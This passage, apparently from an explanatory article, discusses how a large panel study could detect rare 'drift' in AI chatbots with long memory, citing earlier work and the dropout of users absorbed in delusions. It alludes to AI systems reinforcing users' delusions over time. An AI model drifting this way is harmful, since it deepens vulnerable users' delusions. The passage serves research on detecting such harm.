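If 1% of instances drifted, a panel of 3,000 should contain about 30 of them, but it would probably miss drift as rare as one instance in 10,000.

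Nobody has run a study on this scale. Jain and colleagues ran an earlier, smaller one with 38 people over two weeks. According to MIT EECS, it kept each person's conversations in a single context window, so it tested a long history rather than a commercial memory system. Testing a commercial system this way would need the provider's cooperation.

People who become absorbed in a delusion might drop out, and they are the participants researchers would most want to keep. Participants could agree at the start to let software run one last test on their final saved copy. The people who stay present a harder problem. Moore and colleagues call for long-term studies designed to avoid harming participants, and researchers who saw someone in Brooks's position would have to step in within days. Researchers could then learn from the panel how often drift begins, but they would underestimate how far it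 goes when nobody is checking.
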